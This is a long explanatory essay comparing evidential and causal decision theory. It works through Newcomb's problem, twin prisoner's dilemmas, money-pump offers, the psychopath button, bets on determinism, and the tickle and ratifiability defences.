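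Even by this causal standard, EDT can do better than CDT in Newcomb's problem. A predictor who studies eye movements or brain activity may detect which theory a person follows. The theory then directly affects the contents of the box, and the second assumption fails. Let Δ be the amount by which imposing CDT instead of EDT raises the probability that the predictor forecasts two boxes. Sjölander shows that CDT does better only if Δ is less than the small prize divided by the large one, which is 0.001 with the usual sums. If Δ is larger, the policy-maker should teach everyone EDT. If the predictor uses only facts that a change of theory would not alter, such as age and education, Δ is zero and CDT yields $1,000 more.

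Causal theorists can accept this without giving up two-boxing. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that they may think it rational, before meeting the predictor, to cultivate a disposition to take one box, since the disposition can cause the predictor to fill the box. They deny that this makes it rational to take only one box later. Once the predictor has filled the box or left it empty, an agent who takes only that box still leaves $1,000 behind.

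## The case for evidential decision theory

Evidential decision theorists think an agent should consider everything it expects to accompany an act, not only the act's effects. In Jeffrey's theory, an act's value is how good the agent expects the world to be if it performs that act. If one act has a higher value than any other, evidential theorists think that settles what the agent should do.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano defends the theory in this way in *EDT vs CDT* (2018). His basic argument is that an agent should choose by the results it ought to expect, and that the values CDT assigns to actions are often not what the agent should expect from them. Suppose that in Newcomb's problem the predictor is 90% accurate and a causal agent is almost sure that it will take both boxes. The agent gives the opaque box about a 10% chance of being full, so it values taking one box at about $100,000.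 But if it did take one box, it would expect $900,000. A causal theorist can answer that the agent uses the $100,000 only for comparison with the $101,000 for taking both boxes, not as a forecast, and that the $1,000 difference is all its choice can affect.

EDT also needs no account of causation, a subject on which philosophers disagree, because an evidential agent calculates from its probabilities alone. Those probabilities already reflect whatever the agent knows about causes. For example, someone who knows that seat belts save lives will think she is more likely to survive a crash given that she wears one. In his 2014 book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, Ahmed treats EDT as the default for this reason and asks whether the additional causal information ever improves a decision.

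In one of his cases, a causal link makes no difference to the probabilities. A predictor tells a medieval soldier that he will be dead by the end of tomorrow's battle. Such predictions come true 99% of the time, whether or not the soldier wears armour. Armour costs thirty florins, probably the soldier's last. It stops swords, but given the prediction, buying it makes his survival no more likely, so EDT recommends spending the money on getting drunk. In *Decision and foreknowledge*, Gallow argues that knowing the results of one's choices in advance creates no new problem for CDT. He thinks that some of the supposed problems are not problems, some are faults in our theories of what to suppose when we imagine acting differently, and the rest are old objections in a new form.

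EDT's simplicity matters little if its advice is bad, and causal theorists think it advises "managing the news", or choosing acts because they would be good news rather than because they cause good outcomes. In *EDT vs CDT 2* (2018), Christiano himself says he had left out an important argument for CDT, which is that EDT can involve conditioning on impossible events. Defenders of EDT therefore focus largely on cases where CDT seems to give worse advice.

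### Why the one-boxers are rich

In Newcomb's problem, almost everyone who takes one box leaves with a million dollars, and almost everyone who takes both leaves with a thousand. *Newcomb University*, a dialogue about causal decision theory, quotes Ahmed's 2018 remark that one-boxing will enrich us as surely as water will wet us. Defenders of one-boxing therefore ask why two-boxers aren't rich if they are so rational. Lewis, himself a two-boxer, gave this argument its usual name in the title of a 1981 paper, "Why Ain'cha Rich?".

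Causal theorists accept that one-boxers usually end up richer. Wolfgang Schwarz holds that taking both boxes is rational, although most people who do so leave with $1,000 and most of those who "irrationally" take one leave with a million. On this view, the predictor rewards irrationality. One-boxers usually choose between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, while two-boxers usually choose between nothing and $1,000, and only the two-boxers take the larger sum available to them. Similarly, if a billionaire gave a million dollars to everyone who believed the Earth was flat, nobody would take flat-earthers' wealth as evidence about the shape of the Earth.

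The comparison with the billionaire is not quite fair, because he pays for a belief, whatever the believer does later, while Newcomb's predictor responds only to the choice it foresees. It treats a causal theorist who takes one box on a whim the same as a convinced evidential theorist, so the money depends on the act and not the reasoning behind it. Causal theorists can still insist that the money depends on the prediction, which has already been made.

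As in Neal's impersonal version of the problem, the evidential theorist compares all one-boxers with all two-boxers, while the causal theorist compares only one-boxers and two-boxers whose boxes have the same contents. One-boxers end up richer, which doesn't settle which comparison matters, but does rule out one defence of CDT, that following it tends to make people better off in problems of this kind.

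### A Prisoner's Dilemma with an exact copy

The complaint about rewarding irrationality is weaker when there is no predictor. Suppose that engineers make an exact copy of a computer program, put the two programs far apart, and give them identical inputs. The programs are deterministic, so the same input always leads to the same output. Each wants money for itself and doesn't care about the other. Each must either take $1,000 or have $1,000,000 sent to the other, at no cost to itself.

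| | Copy sends the million | Copy takes the thousand |
|---|---|---|
| Send the million | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take the thousand | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The payoffs are the same as in Newcomb's problem, with the copy in the predictor's place. A causal agent takes the thousand because it cannot affect what its copy does, and taking the thousand leaves it $1,000 better off whatever probability it assigns to the copy sending the million. The copy reasons identically, so each ends up with $1,000. An evidential agent knows that its copy will make the same choice. It values sending at $1,000,000 and taking at $1,000, so it sends, and each ends up with a million.

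The case is persuasive because two of the four cells in the table describe impossible outcomes. Identical deterministic programs produce the same output from the same input, so the copy cannot send while the original takes, or take while the original sends. The argument for taking the thousand relies on both of these cells. It compares $1,001,000, which the program cannot get, with $1,000,000, and it compares $1,000 with $0, which the program also cannot get.

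A causal theorist can reply that this is how a Prisoner's Dilemma always works. A pair of cooperators does better than a pair of defectors, but neither player chooses for the pair, and each cooperator would have had $1,000 more if it alone had acted differently. The trouble is that, while an ordinary prisoner might have acted differently alone, one of these programs could have done so only by malfunctioning.

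Neal's argument that a causal agent should take one box because it might be the predictor's simulation does not apply here. A program may well be unsure which of the two it is, but either way the money it sends goes to the other one. So under CDT, it should send the money only if it cares about the other's money more than a thousandth as much as it cares about its own.

The evidential argument does not depend on perfect copying either. With these payoffs, an evidential agent sends whenever the programs are more than 50.05% likely to match, the same threshold as in Newcomb's problem. But imperfect copies can choose differently, which makes the causal argument available again. In an interview posted as *Christiano decision theory excerpt*, Christiano guesses that most people on the street would cooperate with a twin, though not by a large majority.

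### The adversarial offer

The causal agents in these stories end up with less money than they could have had, but they never hand over money they already have. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) looked for a case where a causal agent could walk away without losing anything but chooses not to.

A seller offers two boxes for $1 each. The buyer may buy either one, or neither, but not both. Yesterday the seller predicted what the buyer would do and put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not buy. The buyer and the seller both believe that her prediction is right with probability 0.75. The buyer's net gains are these:

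| | Forecast: box 1 | Forecast: box 2 | Forecast: neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy box 1 | −$1 | $2 | $2 |
| Buy box 2 | $2 | −$1 | $2 |
| Buy neither | $0 | $0 | $0 |

A causal buyer reasons that the money is already in place. Whatever the forecast was, at least one box contains $3, so the probabilities that it gives to "box 1 is full" and "box 2 is full" must add up to at least 1. At least one of them is therefore 0.5 or more. Buying that box is worth at least

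0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50

and declining is worth nothing, so the causal agent buys.

But the seller has probably foreseen which box it would choose and left that one empty. The chance that the box it buys contains the money is only 25%, which makes its average result

0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25

An evidential agent uses this second figure for each box and, because the figure is below zero, keeps its dollar. The causal agent accepts the figure only after paying, when it takes its own purchase as evidence that the box is probably empty and regrets buying it.

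The seller can also turn the average loss into a certain one. She made her prediction on Sunday, and the buyer is due to see the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. A causal agent can foresee that on Tuesday it will buy a box and lose an average of $0.25, so it pays. It has then lost $0.20 for certain, though it could have lost nothing by refusing both offers, as an evidential agent does.

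Ahmed's *Frustration and Delay* uses the same mechanism with larger sums. A brain scan has already identified which of two boxes the agent will end up taking, and the other box holds $1,000,000. The agent can take a box now, or accept $1,000 and choose between the boxes in five minutes. A causal agent about to choose gives at least one box a 50% or greater chance of holding the million, so it values that box at $500,000 or more. But it expects that if it waits, it will pick the empty box. It therefore turns down the $1,000 and immediately takes a box, which turns out to be empty.

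Causal theorists might say that nobody could set up such an offer. Neal argued that no ordinary predictor could run Ahmed's insurance game, and he is interested in whether the same argument applies here. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that the seller only needs to predict slightly better than chance. If she is right with probability ½ + ε about which box a committed buyer will choose, she can profit by putting any sum between $2 and $2/(1 − 2ε) in the other box. A seller who is right 55% of the time could use $2.10. A causal buyer would still value one of the boxes at 5 cents or more above its price, and the seller would make about 5.5 cents on each sale. People are at least this predictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer cite an online rock-paper-scissors program that by October 2020 had reportedly beaten its human opponents 61% more often than they beat it, over about 2.2 million rounds. A seller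 who has the source code of a deterministic program can predict it perfectly.

Tossing a coin to choose a box would make the choice unpredictable and earn the buyer money. But CDT never makes an agent strictly prefer the coin, since a random choice between two boxes can't be worth more than the better of them. A causal agent that breaks ties alphabetically follows CDT just as well. The seller could also empty both boxes whenever she sees the buyer use a coin. Buying at random would then *cause* the loss, and a causal agent would go back to choosing a box by reasoning.

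Other repairs change the theory itself:

- A requirement that the act be ratifiable does not help unless the buyer can randomise undetected. On the supposition that it has decided to buy one box, the other looks better, and on the supposition that it has decided to buy neither, both look better.
- An agent that settles its whole policy in advance by causal reasoning will not pay on Monday, because buying nothing on either day is plainly better. If it meets only the Tuesday offer, it still buys.
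- An agent that refuses to settle on one probability for each box, and judges every act by the worst of several sets of probabilities, declines. It also still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

The third repair, suggested by Oesterheld and Conitzer, seems the most promising because it keeps the principle that an agent should never choose a causally dominated act. But it gives up the view, held by most causal theorists, that a rational agent maximises expected utility using a single set of probabilities. A causal theorist may prefer to make no repair and accept the loss. Causal agents already disagree with their earlier selves in Newcomb's problem, where they would pay beforehand to be bound to one box, and evidential agents do the same when both boxes are transparent. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that in each of those cases an event separates the earlier self from the later one,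 because the predictor makes the forecast or the agent sees the money. No such event happens between Monday and Tuesday. The agent merely comes to view the purchase as its present choice instead of a future event.

### The psychopath button

In 2007 Andy Egan published a counterexample to CDT that involves no predictor or seller. Paul can press a button that would kill all psychopaths. He would like to live in a world without psychopaths, but he would rather live with them than die. He is fairly sure that he is not a psychopath and that only a psychopath would press the button.

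Let leaving the button alone be worth 0, killing the psychopaths and surviving be worth 10, and dying be worth −100. Paul is now 5% confident that he is a psychopath, but he would be 90% confident if he learned that he was going to press. The two theories value pressing as follows:

- CDT: 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5
- EDT: 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 100 = −89

Under CDT, Paul should press the button, and under EDT he should not. Most people find it obvious that he should not. The smoking lesion is awkward for EDT because smoking does not cause cancer in that case, but here pressing the button would kill Paul if he were a psychopath. The theories differ on how likely he should think it is that he is one.

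Many causal theorists reply that Paul has stopped thinking too early. In a procedure that Brian Skyrms developed and Joyce later defended, an agent's beliefs about its own act change as it deliberates. Fusco's *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* illustrates this with an older story about a traveller who must go to Damascus or Aleppo. Death will be waiting in the city listed in his appointment book, which was written weeks ago and almost certainly names the city she will choose. If she is at first 60% confident that the book names Damascus, and survival is worth 10, then Aleppo is worth 6 and Damascus 4. But as she sets off for Aleppo, she becomes more confident that she will arrive there, and hence that the book names Aleppo, so Damascus begins to look better. Skyrms's agent raises the probability of acts that look better than its present mixture of inclinations, lowers the probability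 of those that look worse, revises its beliefs about the world to match, and repeats until nothing changes.

Suppose Paul would be only 1% confident that he was a psychopath if he learned he was not going to press. As he becomes more inclined to press, he takes this as evidence that he is a psychopath. Once he is about 9% confident that he will press, he is also about 9% confident that he is a psychopath, and pressing is worth 0.91 × 10 − 0.09 × 100, or roughly zero. Any stronger inclination would make pressing look worse than not pressing, so his deliberation stops there.

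This explains why a careful causal agent need not simply press, but it doesn't give the verdict that most people want. *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision* (Sandgren and Williamson 2020) describes the options in a similar case: Joyce's theory leaves the agent indifferent between the two acts, while other causal theorists tell it to randomise between them. Either way, pressing remains acceptable. Deliberation helps even less in the adversarial offer. At least one box is full whatever the buyer believes about its own choice, so at every stage some box looks worth at least 50 cents more than it costs, and declining never looks as good as buying it.

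### Bets on the past

The laws of nature can take the place of the seller and the predictor in a bet about determinism. McNamara's *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism* gives the simplest version. The agent may accept or decline a bet that pays $1 if P is true and costs $1 if P is false, where P is the proposition that the agent's accepting follows from the laws of nature and the earlier state of the world. If the agent is certain that the past and the laws determine everything it does, it knows that P is true if it accepts and false if it declines, so it knows that it will win $1 by accepting.

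A causal agent cannot affect the past or the laws, so it holds the probability of P fixed. If it starts out 30% confident that it will accept, it values the bet at 0.3 × $1 − 0.7 × $1 = −$0.40 and declines. Skyrms's procedure would only make it more inclined to decline.

Ahmed's own version is harsher, because the initial probabilities don't matter. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, presents it with these payoffs, where P now says that yesterday's state of the universe and the laws together determine that the agent does *not* raise its arm:

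| | P true | P false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise arm | $10 | −$1 |
| Do not raise arm | $1 | −$10 |

Raising the arm is $9 better in each column, so CDT recommends it. But raising it shows that P is false, so the agent loses $1, while leaving it down shows that P is true, so the agent wins $1. The $10 prize and the $10 loss are both impossible. An evidential agent therefore leaves its arm down, and Ahmed and Kment both think that this is right.

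The bet has the same structure as the deterministic twins case, but there is no question of one player affecting another. Dominance favours raising the arm just as it favours taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, so a causal theorist who wants to take both boxes but leave the arm down needs to explain how the cases differ.

Joyce denies that the bet presents a real choice. In his view, if each state of the world allows only one act, the agent is finding out what it will do, not deciding. He says this only about choices whose payoffs depend on facts that settle the act, not about all choices in a deterministic world. Sandgren and Williamson ask why caring about such a fact should mean that the agent has no choice. An agent that doesn't know what it is determined to do can still weigh the alternatives, just as it would when deciding whether to carry an umbrella.

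Joyce also argues that an agent that isn't certain of determinism should set aside the possibility that its act is predetermined when it chooses. Kment answers with another bet. Betting on determinism pays $1,000,000 if determinism is true and nothing if it is false. Betting against it loses $1,000,000 if determinism is true and pays $1 if it is false. An agent that was almost certain of determinism but set that possibility aside would bet against it, risking $1,000,000 to win $1. That is hard to accept, and it suggests that agents do have to choose well when their acts may be predetermined.

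Sandgren and Williamson prefer to change CDT. In their *selective* causal decision theory, an agent first rules out any outcome it knows would violate the laws of nature. For each act, it then spreads its probability over the remaining states and calculates causal expected utility as usual. In Ahmed's bet, this leaves one outcome for each act. Raising the arm is worth −$1 and leaving it down is worth $1, so the agent leaves it down. In an ordinary Newcomb problem, the agent rules out nothing and still takes both boxes.

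Proponents of the selective theory deny that it amounts to EDT. They say the agent ignores the $10 prize because trying to win it is futile, not because raising the arm would be bad news. Kment describes a bet that tests the distinction. Yesterday someone tossed a coin with a 60% chance of landing tails, and the agent has not seen the result. If the agent raises its arm, it wins $1 if either P is true or the coin landed heads. If it leaves its arm down, it wins $1 if both P is true and the coin landed tails. Each act can lawfully win or lose, so the selective theory excludes no outcomes. It then recommends raising the arm, which seems to win in more states. But if the agent raises its arm, P is false, so it wins only if the coin landed heads, which has a 40% chance. If it leaves its arm down, P is true, so it wins if the coin landed tails, which has a 60% chance. Excluding whole outcomes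 is too crude, since the agent also needs to ignore some of the ways an outcome could come about.

### Bets on the laws

In a separate example from Ahmed, a scientist is almost certain that a particular set of deterministic laws, L, is true. She must endorse or deny L at the end of a paper, and she cares only about being right. She should obviously endorse it. *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* (Williamson and Sandgren, 2021) lays out Ahmed's argument that CDT nevertheless permits her to deny it.

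The argument depends on what would have happened if she had acted differently. On Lewis's standard account, the past would have been the same until shortly before the act, and then a small "miracle", a local breach of the actual laws, would have led her to do something else. Suppose that endorsing L would be correct. There are two possibilities:

1. She does endorse L, and L is true. If she had denied it, the past would have been the same but her act different, so L would have been false. Her denial would have been correct.
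2. She denies L, but would have been correct to endorse it. L would then have been true, with the same past, in a world where she endorsed it. If L were also true in the actual world, the same past and the same laws would have made her endorse it here too. She did not, so L is actually false, and her denial is correct.

So whenever she would be correct to endorse L, she would also be correct to deny it. The probability that she would be correct to deny L is therefore at least as high as the probability that she would be correct to endorse it, and CDT allows her to deny L however strong her evidence for it.

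Williamson and Sandgren think that the miracles cause the problem. Everyone agrees that the scientist cannot affect the laws, so "L is true" and "L is false" should count as dependency hypotheses. Lewis's formula then values endorsing L at the probability that L is true and denying L at the probability that it is false, so she endorses it. A causal theorist can justify this by saying that we should evaluate a different act by imagining an impossible world, where the past and the laws stay as they are but she acts differently. Or the theorist can take the bet to be about the laws of the actual world, whatever the laws might have been elsewhere.

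This repair handles the scientist's case but doesn't help with Ahmed's other bet, where holding the past and the laws fixed is what makes raising the arm look $9 better. Williamson and Sandgren therefore need to combine it with their selective theory. McNamara looks for a single explanation in the way statements about what would have happened depend on context. Suppose Fred steps back from the edge of a roof. One person may truly say that he would have died if he had jumped. Another, who knows that Fred would never have jumped without a net below, may truly say that he would have lived. McNamara argues that CDT goes wrong in deterministic cases because its usual version is not sensitive enough to such shifts in context.

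The philosopher Adam Elga turned the difficulty into a proof in 2022. Fusco sets it out with a deterministic theory D, which the agent strongly believes, and a proposition H about the distant past. H says that the world began in one of the ways that, if D is true, lead the agent to raise its hand. The agent may face either of two problems:

- *A bet on D.* Raising its hand wins a prize if D is true. Keeping it down wins the same prize if D is false.
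- *A Newcomb problem.* The agent receives a large sum m if H is true, whatever it does. Keeping its hand down adds a small sum t.

A causal theorist wants the agent to raise its hand in the bet, since D is probably true, and to keep it down in the Newcomb problem, since that adds t either way. On the supposition that the agent raises its hand, let *a* be the probability that H and D are both true, and *b* the probability that H is true and D is false. On the supposition that it keeps its hand down, let *d* be the probability that H is true and D is false, and *f* the probability that both are false. Elga assumes that the agent always gives zero probability to any combination that D rules out, such as D and H both being true while the hand stays down.

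Raising the hand is then better in the bet only if *a* > *d* + *f*. In the Newcomb problem, raising it is worth *m* × (*a* + *b*) and keeping it down is worth *m* × *d* + *t*. For keeping it down to be better however small *t* is, *a* + *b* must be at most *d*. But then *a* is also at most *d*, which contradicts the bet's requirement that *a* > *d* + *f*. So no way of supposing an act, causal or otherwise, can give both results. An evidential agent avoids the contradiction because it is willing to raise its hand in both problems.

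Fusco accepts the proof but denies that it refutes CDT. The proof assumes that the agent uses the same probabilities in both problems, but a deliberating causal agent changes its beliefs in response to the prizes. It can become more confident that it will raise its hand when it faces the bet, and so more confident of H. In the Newcomb problem, it becomes more confident that it will keep its hand down, and so less confident of H. The agent may therefore begin both problems with the same beliefs but end with different ones. If it faces both problems at once, their payoffs are added together. Keeping the hand down then dominates only if t is larger than the prize in the bet, so CDT is not committed to recommending it.

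This is a good answer to Elga's proof as stated, but it doesn't address Ahmed's arm-raising bet, in which the causal agent prefers the losing act whatever it believes. Fusco's own example also shows that deliberation can leave a causal agent with less money. A reliable predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if she predicted that the agent would stay there, or $15 in Secaucus if she predicted that it would go there. An agent that begins 75% confident of staying values Hoboken at $7.50 and Secaucus at $3.75. Skyrms's procedure makes it ever more confident of staying, so it stays and collects $10. An evidential agent compares $10 with $15 and goes to Secaucus. Fusco favours a looser procedure that lets a causal agent pass through beliefs on which its prospects look worse in order to reach ones on which they look better. That permits the trip to Secaucus but does not require it.

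### When the answer depends on predetermination

Kment draws a different lesson from Ahmed's bets: each theory is right about some cases. An agent should accept the facts that its decision cannot affect, and should evaluate each act on the assumption that the act is compatible with them. If the agent thinks that those facts already determine what it will do, this assumption tells it a great deal about them. If it thinks that they leave its act open, the assumption tells it nothing. Kment shows that the value of an act A then comes to

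**w × (value of A under EDT, if the act is predetermined) + (1 − w) × (value of A under CDT, if it is not)**

where w is the agent's confidence that its act is predetermined, given that A is compatible with the facts it cannot affect. An agent that is certain of determinism leaves its arm down in Ahmed's bet. It also takes one box in Newcomb's problem and, by the same reasoning, sends the million to its exact copy. An agent certain that its act is not predetermined takes both boxes.

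This produces a sudden jump. Suppose the predictor is 99% accurate and the agent thinks the opaque box is equally likely to be full or empty. If the agent believes that the past gives one of its acts a 99.99% chance but doesn't settle which act it will perform, taking one box is worth $500,000 and taking both is worth $501,000. If it becomes certain that the past does settle this, the values change to $990,000 and $11,000. Kment replies that the jump isn't mysterious, because the probabilities that determine these values jump too. That explains the jump, but a critic may still doubt that the last hundredth of a percentage point should matter so much.

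Kment's theory also favors EDT more than an even compromise would. With the same figures, an agent that thinks it equally likely to take one box or two should, on this theory, take one box if it is more than about 0.2% confident that its act is predetermined. Taking one box loses the agent $1,000 if its act isn't predetermined, but is worth $979,000 if it is. So anyone who accepts Kment's reasoning and gives determinism even a small chance of being true will usually choose as an evidential agent does.

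## The view that the two theories agree for an agent that knows its own reasons

Kment settles the dispute by weighting the two theories according to the agent's confidence in determinism. An older proposal holds that the two theories favour the same act once the agent takes into account what it knows about its own beliefs and desires. On this view, EDT gives bad advice about the smoking lesion only because the agent has left that knowledge out. Ellery Eells and Richard Jeffrey developed this idea in the early 1980s, and AI researchers later reached a similar position in a different way.

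### The tickle defence

In the smoking lesion, half of smokers get cancer and 10% of non-smokers do, so an evidential agent who relies on those figures abstains. But the figures describe the whole population, and the agent knows more about itself than that. Suppose the lesion makes people smoke only by giving them a craving. A population of 1,000 might then look like this:

| | Smokers | Smokers with cancer | Non-smokers | Non-smokers with cancer |
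|---|---|---|---|---|
| Craving | 500 | 250 | 100 | 50 |
| No craving | 0 | 0 | 400 | 0 |

The overall rates are still 50% and 10%, but among people with the craving, half get cancer whether or not they smoke. Someone who feels the craving should therefore value smoking at 10 − 0.5 × 100 = −40 and abstaining at −50. She smokes, as she would under CDT. Non-smokers as a group get cancer less often because most of them never had the craving, so giving up cigarettes wouldn't lower her risk.

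The name comes from a thought experiment that Huttegger retells in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (2023). In it, your left little finger tickles whenever Newcomb's predictor has put the million in the box. Once you know whether you feel the tickle, your choice gives you no further information about the box. Eells argued that a rational agent always has a substitute for the tickle in its knowledge of its own beliefs and desires. He assumed that a hidden cause can make a rational person act only by giving her beliefs and desires that recommend the act, and that she knows this.

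Khan (2023) sets out the reasoning formally in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*. Let T be a full description of the agent's beliefs and desires, C the hidden cause, and A the act.

1. C influences A only through T, so P(A | T and C) = P(A | T and not C).
2. Probabilistic independence runs both ways, so P(C | T and A) = P(C | T and not A).
3. An agent that knows T therefore gives C the same probability whichever act it supposes it will perform.

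In Newcomb's problem, the hidden cause is whatever the predictor detected. If the agent's beliefs and desires capture all of it, choosing one box is no longer evidence that the million is there, and an evidential agent takes both boxes. The tickle defence therefore reconciles the theories by making EDT give the causal answer, which doesn't help anyone who favours EDT because it recommends taking one box.

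Neal's revised lesion, which disposes people to reason causally, violates Eells's assumption because it affects how people decide rather than what they want. Eells dismissed such influences as too small to matter compared with an agent's training and general make-up. A better answer may be that an agent who knows which decision theory it follows can condition on that too.

Lewis accepted that the defence works for a fully rational agent, if full rationality includes self-knowledge. But he thought decision theory should also guide people who cannot quite tell how strong their desires are, or whose choices have other causes. Huttegger replies that every theory of rational choice makes demands that people fail to meet. CDT, for example, requires an agent to weigh all the relevant causal relationships. This reply is fair if the aim is to compare the two theories at their best, but it doesn't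 help a smoker who is unsure why she wants a cigarette.

### Ratifiable acts

Jeffrey reached a similar result without mentioning hidden causes. He thought an agent should judge its acts by the beliefs it will have at the end of deliberation, when it has made up its mind. An act is ratifiable if it still looks best on the supposition that one has decided to do it. In symbols, A is ratifiable when, for every alternative B,

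**EU(A, given a decision to do A) ≥ EU(B, given a decision to do A)**

The test treats deciding on an act and performing it as separate events, since an agent might decide on one box and then reach for both. Suppose Newcomb's predictor detects decisions with 90% accuracy and has no way to foresee slips between deciding and acting. The values are then:

| | Decided on one box | Decided on both |
|---|---|---|
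| Take one box | $900,000 | $100,000 |
| Take both boxes | $901,000 | $101,000 |

Taking both boxes is better in each column, so only taking both is ratifiable. The decision has already supplied all the evidence about the prediction, and the act only determines whether the agent gets the extra $1,000.

### Deliberation as a process

Neither Eells nor Jeffrey explained in detail how an agent comes to know its final beliefs and desires. Brian Skyrms tried to explain this with the procedure used by the causal agents in section 3, in which an agent grows more inclined towards whichever act currently looks better. When applied to an evidential agent, the procedure did not produce the agreement that Eells and Jeffrey expected.

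Call the probability of the million given one box, minus its probability given both boxes, the *gap*. For an evidential agent, one-boxing is worth more than two-boxing by

1,000,000 × gap − 1,000

so one box looks better whenever the gap is above 0.001. Skyrms assumed that the gap shrinks to nothing as the agent becomes certain of what it will do. An undecided agent starts with a large gap and leans towards one box. As it grows more certain, the gap shrinks, and when it reaches 0.001 the two acts look equally good and deliberation stops. If the gap is 0.8 when the agent is evenly divided, for example, and shrinks in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is its probability of taking both boxes, it stops with p at about 0.03%. Skyrms described such an agent as almost sure of one box "but never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts". Only an agent that begins nearly certain of taking both boxes ends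 up taking both.

Eells answered in 1984 by adding a sense of urgency that pushes the agent out of indecision. Huttegger objects that urgency is not part of evidential decision theory, so a theory that needs it is a new theory. He instead changes Skyrms's other assumption. In his model, the gap closes as the agent spends time examining its own attitudes, however certain it is about its choice, and then stays closed.

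An undecided agent may lean towards taking one box at first. When the two acts come to look equally good, it keeps deliberating, because the remaining gap means it still has something to learn. Once the gap falls below 0.001, taking both boxes begins to look better, and the agent leans towards that instead. Huttegger shows that deliberation ends in two-boxing from almost any starting point and under many versions of the model.

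The model shows that Skyrms's obstacle is avoidable, but it assumes the most important step, which is that self-examination removes the correlation between act and prediction. Without that correlation, EDT's probabilities become CDT's, so the two theories agree. Huttegger accepts that the correlation may remain when an agent believes the predictor knows more about the agent's decision-making than the agent does. Such an agent thinks that something besides its beliefs, desires and decision rule affects its choice, so in Huttegger's terms it does not act with *integrity*.

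With the usual sums, an evidential agent takes both boxes only if deliberation removes nearly all of the correlation between its choice and the prediction. If it ends deliberation thinking the million is even half a percentage point more likely to be there if it takes one box than if it takes both, it expects to be $4,000 better off with one box. The two theories therefore agree in Newcomb's problem only if the agent knows its own reasons almost completely.

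### Death in Damascus

Khan tests Huttegger's model on the story of the traveller and Death's appointment book. In Khan's version, the traveller, Tereza, is already in Damascus and can stay or flee to Aleppo. The book is right 99% of the time. Survival is worth 10 units of utility, and fleeing subtracts 1.

| | Book names Damascus | Book names Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Tereza stays | 0 | 10 |
| Tereza flees | 9 | −1 |

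Without any special deliberation, EDT clearly recommends staying. Staying is worth 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 10 = 0.1, and fleeing is worth 0.01 × 9 + 0.99 × (−1) = −0.9. Tereza will almost certainly die either way, so she shouldn't pay to travel.

Neither act is ratifiable. If she has decided to stay, Death is probably in Damascus, and fleeing would be worth 8.9. If she has decided to flee, he is probably in Aleppo, and staying would be worth 9.9.

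A causal agent has the same trouble. Let q be its probability that Death is in Aleppo. Staying is worth 10q and fleeing is worth 9 − 10q, so the two are equal when q is 0.45. Leaning towards fleeing raises q, so the agent settles at the inclination to flee that makes q 0.45. Khan puts this inclination at 47.4%, but with these payoffs and 99% accuracy it is 44.9%, since 0.01 + 0.98 × 0.449 is 0.45. Her argument does not depend on the exact figure.

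Does an evidential agent using Huttegger's model end up in the same place? Let x be the probability that Death is in Aleppo if Tereza stays, and y the probability that he is there if she flees. Staying is worth 10x and fleeing is worth 9 − 10y. Fleeing therefore looks better when

x + y < 0.9

and staying looks better when the sum is larger. Huttegger's model requires x and y to approach each other but does not fix how. Khan thinks it most natural for them to meet in the middle, because Tereza has no reason to trust one estimate more than the other. In that case their sum never changes. Tereza begins with x = 0.01 and y = 0.99, which add up to 1, so staying looks better throughout. She ends with both probabilities at 0.5 and staying ahead by 5 to 4. If Death were worse at foreseeing flight, so that y began at 0.8, the sum would be 0.81 and she would become certain of fleeing. In neither case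 does she reach the causal agent's divided state.

In Newcomb's problem, the better act depends on the *difference* between the two conditional probabilities, and deliberation reduces that difference to zero. In Death in Damascus, it depends on their *sum*, which deliberation may not change. Khan concludes that the two theories would agree in Death in Damascus only if the probabilities moved by unequal amounts and at exactly the right speed. The same difficulty affects other unstable cases with this structure, including Egan's psychopath button.

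A defender of the model might question Tereza's final beliefs. She is certain that she will stay and knows that Death is an excellent predictor, yet she thinks he is as likely to be in Aleppo as in Damascus. Huttegger mentions a version of the model for Newcomb's problem in which an agent who becomes certain of taking both boxes also becomes certain that the million is absent. If Tereza's beliefs changed in the same way, she would become convinced that Death was in Damascus as she grew more certain of staying, and fleeing would look better again. She would then be as unstable as the causal agent. Khan's result is therefore a serious problem for the model with the simplest kind of convergence, but less serious for the general idea that self-knowledge makes the two theories agree.

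### Conditioning on every input to the decision

Christiano's argument for agreement starts with causal diagrams. People often object that a theory with no place for causation cannot tell causes from mere correlations. He answers that a causal diagram implies a pattern of probabilistic independence, and that an evidential agent can use this pattern without a further notion of cause. He claims that EDT and CDT agree under two conditions:

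1. The agent's beliefs fit the causal diagram, meaning that they contain all the independencies the diagram implies.
2. The agent conditions on every input to its decision as well as on the act.

To see why, take the diagram of a hidden state that influences both the act and the outcome, and suppose that it influences the act only through the inputs Z. For an evidential agent that knows Z, the probability of an outcome is

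P(outcome | act, Z) = Σ P(outcome | state, act, Z) × P(state | act, Z)

Because Z contains every input to the act, learning the act reveals nothing more about the state, so P(state | act, Z) equals P(state | Z). Replacing the first with the second in the evidential formula gives the causal formula for an agent that already knows Z. The tickle defence is a special case in which the craving is one of the inputs.

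The complete diagram would contain all the computation behind the agent's choice, which is far too much for the agent to think through. Christiano points out that if the parts upstream of the act have no bearing on the decision, the agent can erase them and reason as CDT recommends. On this account, an evidential agent has good reason to use causal reasoning as a shortcut.

Critics object that independencies do not determine a unique diagram. For example, "A causes B, which causes C" and "C causes B, which causes A" imply the same ones. But the agent can sometimes distinguish such diagrams by adding its own decision to them. Suppose the decision affects A. If A causes B, which causes C, then the decision is correlated with all three. If the causation runs from C to B to A instead, the decision is correlated with A alone. The agent needs to distinguish these diagrams only to the extent that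 they differ in what follows from its choice.

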